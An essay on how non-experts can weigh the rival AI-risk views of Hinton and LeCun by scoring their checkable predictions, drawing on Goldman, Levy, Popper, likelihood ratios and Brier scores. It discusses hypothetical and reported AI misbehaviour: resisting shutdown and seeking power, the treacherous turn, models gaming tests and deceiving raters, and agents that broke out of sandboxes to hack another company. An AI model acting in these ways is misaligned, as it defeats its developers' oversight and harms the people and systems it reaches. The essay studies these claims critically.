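# Testing AI Risk Arguments by Predictions That Outsiders Can Check

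## How can outsiders test experts on a subject they cannot judge?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether the systems they are building could one day cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. Leading researchers are divided too. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's counterpart to a Nobel Prize, for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. Hinton puts the chance of extinction through AI in the coming decades at 10 to 20 per cent, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese report on an interview he gave *The Guardian*. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Ma (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people". Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun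 isn't worried about extinction "at all". In this dispute, the worried side thinks catastrophe is a serious possibility, and the unworried side thinks it very unlikely.

Someone without training who hears both men has no direct way to tell which of them is right. Philosophers use the word "novice" for a person who must choose between disagreeing experts but cannot judge their subject. One shortcut is to check how the experts' earlier predictions turned out, and people in the dispute already cite them. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that he loves Hinton but that Hinton's predictions have all been wrong. According to 凤凰网, Hinton replied that he meant his 10 to 20 per cent only to convey that something extremely serious could really happen, not as a prediction. He also said that things people took for pure fantasy a few years ago, such as a group of AIs getting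 out of control and learning to communicate with one another, have now happened. Neither remark amounts to a record, which would list the claims with dates and names and include both the misses and the hits.

*Experts* (Goldman, 2001) gives the standard philosophical statement of this problem. It asks whether people can ever have good reason to trust one of two rival experts more than the other while remaining novices themselves. Unlike a scientist judging a colleague, novices have no opinions of their own about the subject to start from, or don't trust the ones they have, and Goldman assumes that time, cost or ability keeps them from retraining. He lists five sources of evidence they can still use: the arguments the rivals give for their own views and against each other's, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the rivals by people qualified to rate them (including credentials), evidence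 of the rivals' interests or biases, and the rivals' track records.

Most of that list does little to help a novice choose between Hinton and LeCun. They hold the same prize, so their credentials are roughly equal. Bengio shares Hinton's concern, which makes two against one, but Goldman shows how a head count can mislead. If a second expert would agree with the first 80 per cent of the time whether the claim was true or false, that agreement adds no evidence. It adds evidence only if the second expert is more likely to agree when the claim is true, and a novice can seldom find that out.

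Experts' interests can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38 per cent of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those with drug-company sponsors. In AI, though, each side accuses the other of being swayed by its interests. LeCun, who has a new AI company of his own, says that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". Hinton says that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sam Altman understand the risks but would rather have the money, according to Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI”*, a Romanian account of a *Guardian* interview. A novice could also watch a debate and note who has an answer to every point. Goldman counts that as some evidence, but warns that practised debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are.

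Goldman also does not say how to combine his sources of evidence, as Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023) point out in *Non experts*. If most experts support one side but the evidence about experts' interests favors the other, a novice cannot use his method to decide between them. They also object that Goldman's successors treat novices as uniformly competent and unbiased, when real novices vary considerably in how well they assess a message and its source.

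That leaves track records, which Goldman thinks may be the best evidence a novice has.

### Claims a novice cannot judge yet

Goldman's case for track records rests on a distinction between esoteric and exoteric statements. Esoteric statements belong to the experts' subject, and novices cannot assess their truth from what they personally know. Novices can assess the truth of an exoteric statement, either when the expert makes it or later.

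Goldman distinguishes two ways a statement can be esoteric. It is semantically esoteric if the novice doesn't understand it, usually because of technical vocabulary. It is epistemically esoteric if the novice understands every word but cannot tell whether it is true. Vocabulary is the easier barrier to remove, and in the AI dispute, learning a few terms removes a good part of it.

A *language model* is a computer program that calculates which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text. It produces whole answers by repeating this calculation, adding each new word to the text it works from. ChatGPT is a language model with a chat window in front of it. Developers start with an enormous set of adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure changes them little by little, over a vast body of text, until the program's predictions improve. Nobody writes the model's rules by hand.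 Developers can also connect a model to other software that runs some of its output as commands, and they call the result an *agent*.

*Training by reward* usually comes after that stage. The model attempts a task many times, and each attempt gets a score, such as a person's rating or the share of automatic checks that a piece of code passes. Training then makes attempts similar to the high-scoring ones more likely. Because the adjustment depends only on the score, it also makes behaviour more likely when it scored well for reasons the designers never considered.

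A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test problems with a fixed way of marking the answers. Developers and outside testers run different models on it and compare the scores, often as percentages. Anyone can see that one model scored 30 per cent and its successor 90. It is harder to tell whether the benchmark measures the ability it is named after, since the problems might, for instance, have been in the model's training text.

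A novice who knows these terms can follow the sentence "language models trained by reward will find ways to pass their tests without doing the work", but following it doesn't help them decide whether to believe it. Hinton's remark about subgoals is esoteric in the same way, and perhaps more likely to mislead a novice, because it has no jargon from which they could tell that judging it takes expertise.

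### The eclipse over Santa Fe

Goldman recognizes that his proposal seems circular, since a novice can't mark an expert's past answers without knowing the right ones. He resolves this by observing that a statement is esoteric or exoteric only from a particular standpoint, and standpoints change with time.

His example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. (The argument works whether or not one is really due.) In 2000, an ordinary resident of Santa Fe can understand the statement but only guess whether it is true. On the day itself, anyone in the street can check the same statement by looking up. Suppose the residents then learn that an astronomer made this prediction when nobody around them could have known whether it was true, and that she has made many such predictions and kept turning out right. They can infer that she has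 expertise, meaning a stock of information and a method for using it, even if they have none of that expertise themselves and no idea what the method is.

Outsiders can check repairs and cures in the same way. A car owner can't say beforehand which repair will get the engine running, but can watch the mechanic make it and hear the engine start. Goldman adds that the treated system has to recover faster than untreated ones do, since many faults and illnesses clear up by themselves. Predictions similarly need to be compared with what people would have expected anyway.

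They also need protection against luck. Goldman points out that many expert questions have far more than two possible answers, so hardly anyone gets them right by guessing. A doctor picks one medicine among tens of thousands, and the engineers who first aimed a spacecraft at the moon had to choose one series of steps out of indefinitely many. Someone who guesses at ten evenly balanced yes-or-no questions gets them all right about once in a thousand tries. Many people comment on AI, and among a thousand guessers, about one would get a perfect score by chance. A single correct answer out of ten thousand equally likely ones is better evidence than the whole run of ten. A correct prediction that names a benchmark, a score and a month could therefore be much better evidence of expertise than a correct prediction that "AI will become more capable", which is very weak evidence.

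Hinton has made at least one prediction that comes closer to the eclipse example. Mediafax reports him saying that late in 2026 or in 2027 the world will see an AI event on the scale of Chernobyl, something like an AI-based attack on electricity generation that causes a massive loss of power, or an incident that paralyses the financial system for a week. By the end of 2027 everybody will know whether there has been a massive power failure. But novices would depend on investigators to tell them whether an AI system caused it, and the wording leaves unclear whether a three-day banking failure would count. The forecast could therefore still be partly esoteric when its date arrives.

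Goldman concedes that novices will only occasionally know the track records of the experts in front of them, and that a juror in a civil trial can't go and look them up. But he thinks that verifying a few experts can give novices reason to trust many more, because those experts train others and can vouch for them.

Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, is less hopeful that novices will often find what he calls an exoteric record of expert success, meaning one that outsiders can check. Some fields are too young to have one, and in others people don't agree on what counts as success. Both difficulties apply to forecasts of AI catastrophe. Guerrero also wants a separate record of honesty, because an expert may know the truth and have reasons not to tell it. Outsiders can check some of the signs he lists, such as whether someone keeps repeating a claim after a public refutation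 without answering it.

It is also possible that nobody on either side has the relevant expertise. Bach notes in *In Defence of Armchair Expertise* that experts in stock brokerage, clinical psychiatry and long-term political forecasting generally do no better than novices. He writes that researchers agree this is because reliable expertise develops only where people get feedback on their judgements while they train, and those fields supply little of it. People who forecast how next year's AI models will behave get feedback within a year, but nobody has had feedback on forecasts of human extinction.

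### Does reading a track record take expertise too?

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2024) argues that Goldman's whole approach fails where novices need it most, because applying the five sources well in a lasting dispute takes the expertise that novices lack. He accepts that the sources are sensible and that people already use them. He also accepts that anyone can recognize some successes. He says he has little hope of understanding how ChatGPT works, for example, but can easily tell when it has broken down and is producing nonsense.

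In the mechanic example, the new brake pads work, which shows that the mechanic knows how to fit brake pads but not that the old ones needed replacing. The same problem arises with AI. If a company holds back a model on safety grounds and nothing terrible happens, the worried side can credit the delay, and the unworried side can reply that there was never anything to fear. A novice who watched the whole episode still can't tell which of them is right.

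Even death counts may not settle whether a prediction was accurate. Levy's example is the 2008 recession. By one estimate, it caused at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America, and by another, more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in the richer countries. But there is also evidence that overall mortality tends to fall in recessions, and specialists haven't reconciled these findings. Levy asks how laypeople could judge the accuracy of past predictions if specialists can't agree on it even for something as measurable as death.

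Levy suspects that when a record is clear and easy to read, people read it and the dispute dies out. The disputes that survive are therefore those in which the parties contest the record itself or its relevance. A novice who tries to referee them is no more reliable than a specialist who pronounces on someone else's field, a habit philosophers call epistemic trespassing. On Levy's account, people who check records and credentials are mostly extending their existing trust in institutions to new people and claims. Those who started out trusting the wrong sources will therefore end up further astray, however conscientiously they check.

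The AI dispute gives him a good example. In July 2026 agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Hinton likens the episode to the partial nuclear meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and he blames badly designed sandboxes, the closed-off computing environments that should have contained them. A novice can establish that the break-in happened, but it seems to take an expert to decide whether it was a warning of worse to come or a lapse in ordinary computer security.

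Levy's objection is strong against attempts to score the dispute as a whole but weaker against narrow claims, so a reply to him would have to rely on those. Each prediction would need a criterion for success that the two sides had set beforehand, at least in their published work, and that a person with no opinion about AI could apply. The two sides must also have disagreed about how likely the outcome was, since an outcome that both thought equally likely favours neither, however striking it is. Somebody would also have to collect the predictions without leaving out the embarrassing ones. Experts who passed this test would earn trust on similar questions, but extending that trust to questions about machines far more capable than people would need a separate argument.

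Levy's paper leaves room for such a reply in two ways. Levy claims that a useful record would already have ended the dispute, but this assumes that the record has been available. Many predictions about AI have come due only in the past year or two, so the dispute may continue because the results are new. He also allows, in a footnote, that a person judging between experts can build on whatever the experts agree about. This matters because outsiders rarely see AI events for themselves, the way the people of Santa Fe would see their eclipse. They read accounts, and deciding which one to believe is a smaller version of the original problem. But when Hinton and LeCun both accept that OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face, a novice can treat that much as settled without trusting one man over the other.

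## Which steps in the argument for AI catastrophe can be checked?

A prediction about AI bears on the dispute only if it belongs to somebody's argument, so a novice first has to find out what the worried side is arguing. There is no official version. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that their critics have "no single text" for them to answer. The three founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI. In their view the nearest thing to a standard text is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Still, most versions from the past two decades have roughly the same skeleton:

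1. Developers build AI systems that can plan, and that outperform people at work that brings power, such as science, strategy and persuasion.
2. They train these systems on imperfect measures of what they want.
3. The systems acquire goals that their makers did not intend.
4. Those goals lead the systems to seek power and resist correction.
5. The systems hide this, or people notice and cannot stop them.
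6. People lose control for good.

Hinton's remark about subgoals belongs to step 4, the oldest part of the argument and the one philosophers have disputed most.

### Why a chess robot might resist being switched off

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that advanced AI systems of any design would share certain tendencies, whatever their goals. In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he used the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play once it is switched off, so it would give a very low rating to any action that lets this happen. Extra resources would help it play, so it would also try to steal them, and it would break into other machines and copy itself. It would do this even if nobody had given it a fear of death or a dislike of people. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless explicitly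 counteracted. That exception makes the argument harder to test, because a system that shuts down when told to may never have had the drive, or its developers may have trained the drive away.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned the idea into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine might care only about calculating the digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means because these would raise their chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations. Bostrom discusses five such means: surviving, keeping one's present goals, becoming smarter, improving technology, and acquiring resources. Even an agent with a modest goal might seek a lot of resources. For example,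 an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using spare resources to recheck the count, as long as it had no better use for them.

Bostrom argues that intelligent agents would tend to acquire resources, but he qualifies this claim more than people who repeat it usually do. He writes that agents may often find acquiring resources not worth the effort if they can't do it easily, or if they have equally powerful rivals. The claim is strongest for a superintelligence that nobody can oppose, so it is poor evidence against him if a weak system doesn't take over other people's computers.

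*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) examines a well-known 2021 attempt by Alexander Turner and colleagues to prove a version of the thesis mathematically. In a simplified version of their argument, an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose between two others. It values all three differently, so there are six ways it could rank them. Shutdown comes first in two of these rankings, and in the other four the agent does better by staying on. If staying on gives it ten outcomes to choose from, shutdown comes first in only one eleventh of the rankings. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that, across the ways of shuffling rewards among outcomes, the choice that keeps more outcomes available tends to be the best one.

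Thorstad replies that the count doesn't show which ranking a real system will have. He gives the example that he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more rankings in which a crime comes first, but it hardly makes him more likely to commit one. He also imagines replacing shutdown with a large closed network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. By the same counting method, most agents would choose to enter it and never leave. He seems right that the theorem can't predict how trained systems will behave without some account of how training affects them.

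Steps 2 and 3 are supposed to supply that account, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) starts from those steps. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure can stop tracking what people care about once somebody optimises it hard. The paper describes two gaps. First, developers cannot state exactly what they want in mathematical form, so they train on a stand-in. Second, training fails to satisfy even the stand-in perfectly, because a model of finite size can represent only some solutions, it learns from limited data, and the search for the best settings stops short. The total error is the sum of these three shortfalls, which cannot be negative and in practice are never zero.

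None of that is controversial, and the errors may be small. The contested claim is that under strong optimisation the gap is liable to widen until the system works against its makers' intentions. By then the system would also have the reasons Bostrom gives for resisting correction, and Maier and colleagues expect an irreversible loss of control. They add that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. If they are right, outsiders can't check the most important number in the argument until it is too late to use it.

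Bostrom described the last part of the argument in his book *Superintelligence*. The passage, which appears online as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* (2014), introduces the treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes without warning once it is strong.

### More than two sides

Yudkowsky and Soares accept all six steps and think that anyone who builds a superhuman AI with present methods will kill everybody. Others who worry about catastrophe describe different paths to it. Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback at OpenAI, described in 2019 a gradual loss of control in which society gets better and better at pursuing what it can measure. Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022 that training on human approval would, by default, teach a capable system to deceive its raters whenever deception scored better. Daniel Kokotajlo,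 who left OpenAI in 2024, led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. All three start from systems much like today's, so we can infer more from their views than from Bostrom's early papers about what should be visible along the way.

Barnett and colleagues also expect AI to become capable enough to transform the economy. They disagree with the worried side at a later step in the argument, because they think developers will find and fix problems as they go. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a third position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that abilities can advance quickly in the laboratory, but expect businesses and institutions to take decades to adopt them. They also think a system that behaved badly in minor jobs would never get important ones.

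Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that larger language models will remain unreliable and that the returns from enlarging them will shrink. Despite this scepticism, he is concerned about AI. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and he has pressed for strict regulation.

These people agree on some steps and disagree on others. Kokotajlo and Barnett agree with each other, and disagree with Marcus, about whether AI will become very capable soon. But they disagree with each other about whether such systems would try to take control. Even people who agree that humanity will survive can have incompatible reasons. Svarc's *Defending Alignment* discusses four "survival stories" from the philosopher Herman Cappelen and colleagues: science hits a barrier, humanity bans the research, powerful systems turn out to have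 harmless goals, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. If science hits a barrier, nobody will learn whether the other three would have worked.

### What could an outsider see?

The table restates each step as something people could observe and lists who expected it. "Otherwise" covers people who doubted the claim or expected it to matter little.

| Step | Observable claim | Who expected it | Who expected otherwise | How directly an outsider can check it |
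|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Great capability | New models keep succeeding at longer and harder tasks | Kokotajlo; Barnett and colleagues | Marcus; Narayanan and Kapoor, about the speed of economic effects | Fairly directly, with each release: scores carry dates. Whether a test measures the right ability takes expertise |
| 2. Imperfect measures | Models score well without doing the intended work | Maier and colleagues; Christiano; Cotra | Few deny that it can happen; Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to contain it | Directly in single cases, if somebody publishes what the model did. Its frequency depends on developers' reports |
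| 3. Unintended goals | A model pursues the same unwanted end in many different settings | Yudkowsky and Soares; Cotra | Barnett and colleagues; Thorstad, about extreme cases | Poorly: outsiders see conduct, and specialists infer goals from it |
| 4. Seeking power, resisting correction | Systems evade shutdown, copy themselves or take access that nobody gave them | Omohundro; Bostrom, for highly intelligent agents | Thorstad and Svarc, about catastrophic degrees of it | Partly, after a test or an incident: the event is checkable, its cause often disputed |
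| 5. Concealment or failed control | Systems behave better when they detect a test, or operators fail to stop one | Bostrom; Yudkowsky and Soares; Cotra | Narayanan and Kapoor | Partly, when concealment fails. Successful concealment is invisible |
| 6. Irreversible loss | People permanently lose control over their future | Yudkowsky and Soares | Barnett and colleagues; Narayanan and Kapoor | Only afterwards, when the answer is useless |

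The first two rows come closest to Goldman's eclipse. Further down the table, a novice increasingly needs someone else to interpret what happened. Step 3 is especially hard to check because a system's goals can't be observed directly, and a model that does the wrong thing may just have misunderstood the task.

Part of step 6 is a value judgment that no event could confirm or refute. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) separates the claim that humanity will lose power permanently from the claim that this would be an existential catastrophe. Some philosophers dispute the second claim, arguing, for instance, that our artificial successors might be wiser than we are.

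### Why an early success proves little about a late step

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, offers a way to quantify the gap between early and late steps. It divides the argument slightly differently, into six premises about the period up to 2070, and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true. Carlsmith gave 65 per cent to the premise that it will become possible and affordable to build capable systems that can plan and that understand how power would help them. He gave 80 per cent to there being strong incentives to build such systems, and 40 per cent to safe versions being much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use.

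Multiplying the three gives about 21 per cent. Carlsmith's overall estimate was about 5 per cent, so his remaining three premises must together have had a probability of roughly 24 per cent. Suppose a reader had accepted all his numbers and then learned for certain that the first three premises were true. The reader's estimate of catastrophe should have risen from 5 to about 24 per cent, a large increase that still leaves survival about three times as likely as disaster. (In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall figure to more than 10 per cent. He calls his estimates unstable, and says that he has not worded the premises precisely enough for a prediction market.)

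This calculation holds the later probabilities fixed, but real evidence would usually change them too. If early systems lied to people, broke out of closed environments or took resources without permission, Carlsmith would count that as important evidence about how well the methods behind them work, and plausibly about later systems too. The frameworks disagree about how much such evidence applies to later systems, and a novice can't tell from the event alone.

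Thorstad separates three claims that people often conflate when discussing instrumental convergence: that power would help agents achieve many different goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that many will pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help with many of his own goals, and he hopes to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Svarc makes the same point with the example of a father who needs some power to look after his children but has no reason to want ever more of it. If a system dodged a shutdown command, that would support the second claim but would not settle the third.

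The analogy has a weakness, because Thorstad stays out of the bank due to his scruples, and the two sides dispute whether AI systems will have any. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis gives a reason not to assume that scruples come with intelligence, but it concerns what is possible in principle, so it doesn't show that training will fail to produce them. That returns the question to step 3, where the size of the fault matters as much as its existence. Thorstad notes that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. Many confirmed faults of that size would show that developers don't fully control what they build, but not that any system would sacrifice humanity to achieve its goals.

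A failed prediction can weaken the argument more than a successful one strengthens it, because the argument needs every step to hold. Carlsmith says he would be much less worried if AI stopped improving tomorrow and stayed at that level until 2070, at least for that period. He would keep some concern, because systems that lack one of the properties on his list might still seek power.

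## When does a prediction that comes true favour one side?

Suppose a worried researcher predicts that AI models will cheat on their tests, and a year later they do. The researcher was right, but so was anyone on the unworried side who expected the same thing. How much the result should change a novice's mind depends on how likely each side thought it was.

The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a result favours one framework (a connected set of beliefs about how AI systems behave) over a rival. It is the probability of the result if the first framework is true, divided by the probability of the same result if the rival is true. Someone who starts out thinking the two frameworks equally likely has odds of 1 to 1. Multiplying those odds by the ratio gives their new odds, which they can convert to a percentage.

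Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader starts with 50 per cent belief in the worried framework. Cheating had a 90 per cent chance on that framework and a 60 per cent chance on the rival one, so the ratio is 1.5. When cheating occurs, the odds become 1.5 to 1 and the reader's belief rises to 60 per cent. A bolder prediction might have only a 50 per cent chance on the worried framework, but 5 per cent on the rival. If it comes true, the ratio is 10 and belief rises from 50 to about 91 per cent. If a result had a 90 per cent chance on both frameworks, the ratio is 1 and belief stays at 50 per cent.

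The same rule applies when a prediction fails. The chance that the models wouldn't cheat was 10 per cent under the worried framework and 40 per cent under the rival, so if they hadn't cheated, belief in the worried framework would have fallen from 50 to 20 per cent. The safe prediction could therefore raise that belief by 10 points or lower it by 30, while the bold one could raise it by 41 points or lower it by about 16.

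The final percentage also depends on the starting one. A novice who started by giving the worried framework a 5 per cent chance would end up at 7 per cent after the cheating result, or about 34 per cent after the bold one. Two people can therefore agree about the strength of the evidence and still disagree about AI. The percentages also assume that one of the two frameworks is true. If both are wrong, the ratio still shows which did better on this question, but the 91 per cent figure means little.

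The hard part in practice is finding each side's probabilities, because people on both sides publish them less often than they write essays. A novice who guesses them can easily favour the side they already like, so it is better to ask both sides in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes one attempt to do this, with 22 generalist forecasters and subject experts who disagreed about the danger. Without numbers, a novice can at least look for a passage in which the rival side said, before the result, that the predicted event wouldn't happen.

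### Five reports of the same fault

If five laboratories each report a cheating model, their ratios of 1.5 can be multiplied together only if, on each framework, learning about one report leaves the chance of the next one unchanged. Five models that came out of similar training and took similar tests probably share their faults, so after the first report both sides would expect the second. If both then give it 95 per cent, its ratio is 1, and the same goes for the other three. Belief should rise from 50 to about 60 per cent after the first report and stay there. Multiplying all five ratios would instead give about 7.6 and raise belief to 88 per cent.

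The extra reports have some value because they make it less likely that the first laboratory made a mistake. They would count for more if they addressed something the two sides still disputed. For example, if the unworried side had predicted that the cheating would disappear from the next generation of models, finding it there would be a new result with its own ratio.

In *Science*, a lecture on how science differs from pseudo-science, Popper (1957) recalls telling the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919 about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory. Adler had never seen the child, but he immediately explained the case by feelings of inferiority. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that he supposed it was now thousand-and-one-fold. Popper objected that Adler had interpreted each case in the light of earlier ones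 and then counted it as new support. Someone who reads every AI incident as the start of a takeover, or every incident as an ordinary software fault, can collect confirmations in the same way.

### What makes a prediction count

Popper contrasted Adler with Einstein, whose theory implied that the sun's gravity bends starlight. Stars near the sun's edge should therefore appear slightly out of place in photographs taken during an eclipse. Nobody without the theory would have expected this, and the theory would have been seriously undermined if the photographs had shown no shift. Popper held that confirmations should count only when they come from risky predictions like this one. In terms of the likelihood ratio, a prediction is risky when the predicted result is improbable on the rival view.

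A novice can turn this into a few tests. The first is whether the prediction was dated before the result. This matters because, as Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) point out in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, people unconsciously edit their memories and recall having been right when they were wrong. They recommend going by what the person wrote at the time and ignoring later clarifications.

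The wording should also be specific and come with *resolution criteria*, which are rules, fixed in advance, for judging whether the forecast is true or false. "Models will cheat" has none. "By the end of 2027, at least two of these three companies will publish a case in which a model altered the code of its own test" has most of what it needs, although the losing side may still dispute the result. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an author who predicted an AI "Omega point" in 2040, which leaves readers to work out what would count as an Omega point and, more importantly, what wouldn't.

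A prediction that comes true favours one side only if somebody on the other side denied or doubted it. The novice should also count it together with the same person's misses, because a list of only an expert's best predictions would be misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a similar problem in a study that compared a large number of childhood experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. The study found several high correlations, but with so many pairs, some would have looked impressive by chance, and anyone who saw only those would have been misled.

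The inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions show how much the choice of scorer can matter. In 1999 he published a book with many predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split them into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them in random order, counting a prediction as correct if it had come true by 2011. In their 531 judgements, the volunteers rated the prediction true or weakly true 42 per cent of the time and false or weakly false 46 per cent of the time, and they couldn't classify the rest. Kurzweil had commissioned his own counts, which put his score at 102 out of 108 in one case and 127 out of 147 in another. Armstrong and colleagues still call 42 per cent impressive, because many predictions were quite specific. But they conclude that readers should trust his model, which extends trends in computing power, more than his judgement.

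Counting hits and misses works for predictions that something will or won't happen, but careful forecasters give probabilities. The usual measure for these is the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over all the questions. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

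For the two invented predictions, the worried forecaster gave 90 and 50 per cent, and the unworried one gave 60 and 5 per cent. If both events happen, the worried forecaster scores 0.01 and 0.25, an average of 0.13, and the unworried one scores 0.16 and about 0.90, an average of 0.53. If the models cheat but the bold claim fails, the worried forecaster still averages 0.13, while the unworried one improves to 0.08 and wins. Two questions are far too few to judge either forecaster. The scores are also comparable only when both people answered the same questions, since anyone can get an excellent score by forecasting events that are almost certain.

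### The usual faults of AI predictions

Armstrong and colleagues sort predictions about AI into four types. Some are predictions of an outcome, often with a date, such as that a machine will pass a certain test by 2000. Scenarios are predictions of what will follow if something else happens first, and plans are predictions that a certain method will succeed if somebody tries it. The last type is claims about AI in general, such as the claim that it is impossible or Omohundro's argument that a chess robot would resist being switched off.

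Dated predictions are the easiest to check, and their record is poor. Armstrong and colleagues examined 95 predictions from between 1950 and 2012 of when machines would match human thinking. Excluding dates beyond 2100, the standard deviation (a measure of spread) was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. More than a third of all the predictions put the event 15 to 25 years away, and the ones that had already failed followed the same pattern. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this partly to a lack of feedback, and Bach explains the failures of long-term political forecasters the same way.

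General claims have a different fault, because they easily shift from "could" to "would". Armstrong and colleagues think it nearly certain that an AI could develop the drives Omohundro describes, but they find that the much stronger claim, that it very probably would, needs extra assumptions. They point out, for example, that people are intelligent agents too, yet many reject powerful careers. Testing the stronger claim would require counting how many systems resisted, under what conditions, and how many did not.

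Armstrong and colleagues also found that credentials and good manners were bad guides to whether a prediction would come true. In 1955 four scientists, including the founder of information theory, proposed that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. The proposal was careful and well organised, but badly wrong. Ten years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, compared the field to alchemy. He predicted that its optimism would fade and that computers would have trouble with ambiguous language. Armstrong and colleagues call him astoundingly prescient for his time, but think people in 1965 would have been justified in finding him implausible. He did overreach by suggesting that digital computers were near their limit.

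### Is it better to predict a result than to explain it afterwards?

Many people now have an explanation for each thing that AI systems have done. Philosophers have long disputed whether such an explanation counts as much as a prediction. Barnes's *The Paradox of Predictivism* introduces the dispute with a novice who inherits a small fortune and consults two financial advisers. Both can explain in detail why certain investments rose and fell over the past five years, but one gave his account before the five years began and the other gave hers at the end. Both accounts fit the same prices, yet most people would rather hire the first adviser.

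Philosophers say that the first adviser predicted the prices and the second *accommodated* them, meaning she fitted her theory to a result she already had. Most now define the difference by whether the author built the theory to fit the result, regardless of which came first. But Douglas and Magnus, in *State of the field*, note that it is easier to find out when someone made a prediction than what they had in mind while making a theory. The date is therefore usually the more practical test for a novice.

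Popper and his successor Imre Lakatos took the strongest line in favour of prediction. Lakatos, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought of a scientific research programme as a hard core of claims that its supporters won't give up, with a protective belt of other assumptions that they adjust to fit the data. Adjusting the belt is normal. The programme makes progress if each new version also predicts something new and some of those predictions come true, and it defeats a rival by doing this better over the long run. (Neither man would have accepted the arithmetic above. Popper denied that evidence could make a theory even probable.)

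The philosopher Patrick Maher argues for prediction with an example about coins. One person writes down predictions for 100 coin flips, and the first 99 are correct. A second person watches those 99 flips, writes down the results and then guesses the last one. Both say the last flip will be heads. It seems obvious that we should trust the first person more, because getting 99 flips right by luck is so improbable that this person almost certainly has a reliable method. Goldman's residents of Santa Fe reasoned the same way about their astronomer.

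Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, argue that successful predictions are evidence against *overfitting*, which means fitting the random errors in data as well as the real pattern. A curve with enough bends can pass through every point on a graph, but it then goes wrong when new points arrive. A person who had all the points before drawing the curve may have overfitted them without noticing. That is less likely if the curve also runs close to points that arrived later. An account of AI that has gained a new exception after every model release may be overfitted too.

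There are also good arguments against giving prediction extra weight. John Stuart Mill thought that successful predictions mainly impressed the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes argued that people who propose a theory before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, and that this reason, not the order of events, strengthens the theory. Accommodation can also be sound. If a teacher works out the average of a class's test scores, the result fits the scores because she calculated it from them, and nobody would doubt it. Barnes adds the puzzle that gives his book its title. If prediction matters in itself, scientists who want to judge a theory have to know something about its author's life, which seems absurd when they have the theory and all the evidence in front of them.

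A theory devised to explain existing data may even have an advantage over one that predicted the data. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, observes that someone who has committed to a prediction has a motive to manipulate or invent data to confirm it. Nobody can have faked data to fit a theory that didn't exist yet. A milder version of this worry applies to AI researchers who predict a behaviour and then design the experiment that finds it. Dellsén thinks prediction can still have advantages of its own.

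Most philosophers now think a successful prediction matters because it is a sign of some other virtue, such as a reliable method or a theory that nobody has adjusted to fit the data. A person who can check for that virtue directly doesn't need the sign. Hitchcock and Sober accept that it no longer matters who predicted what if we can compare how well each theory balances fit against simplicity. Novices can't make that comparison between rival theories of AI, so they can agree with Keynes and still give more weight to a prediction than to an explanation that came later.

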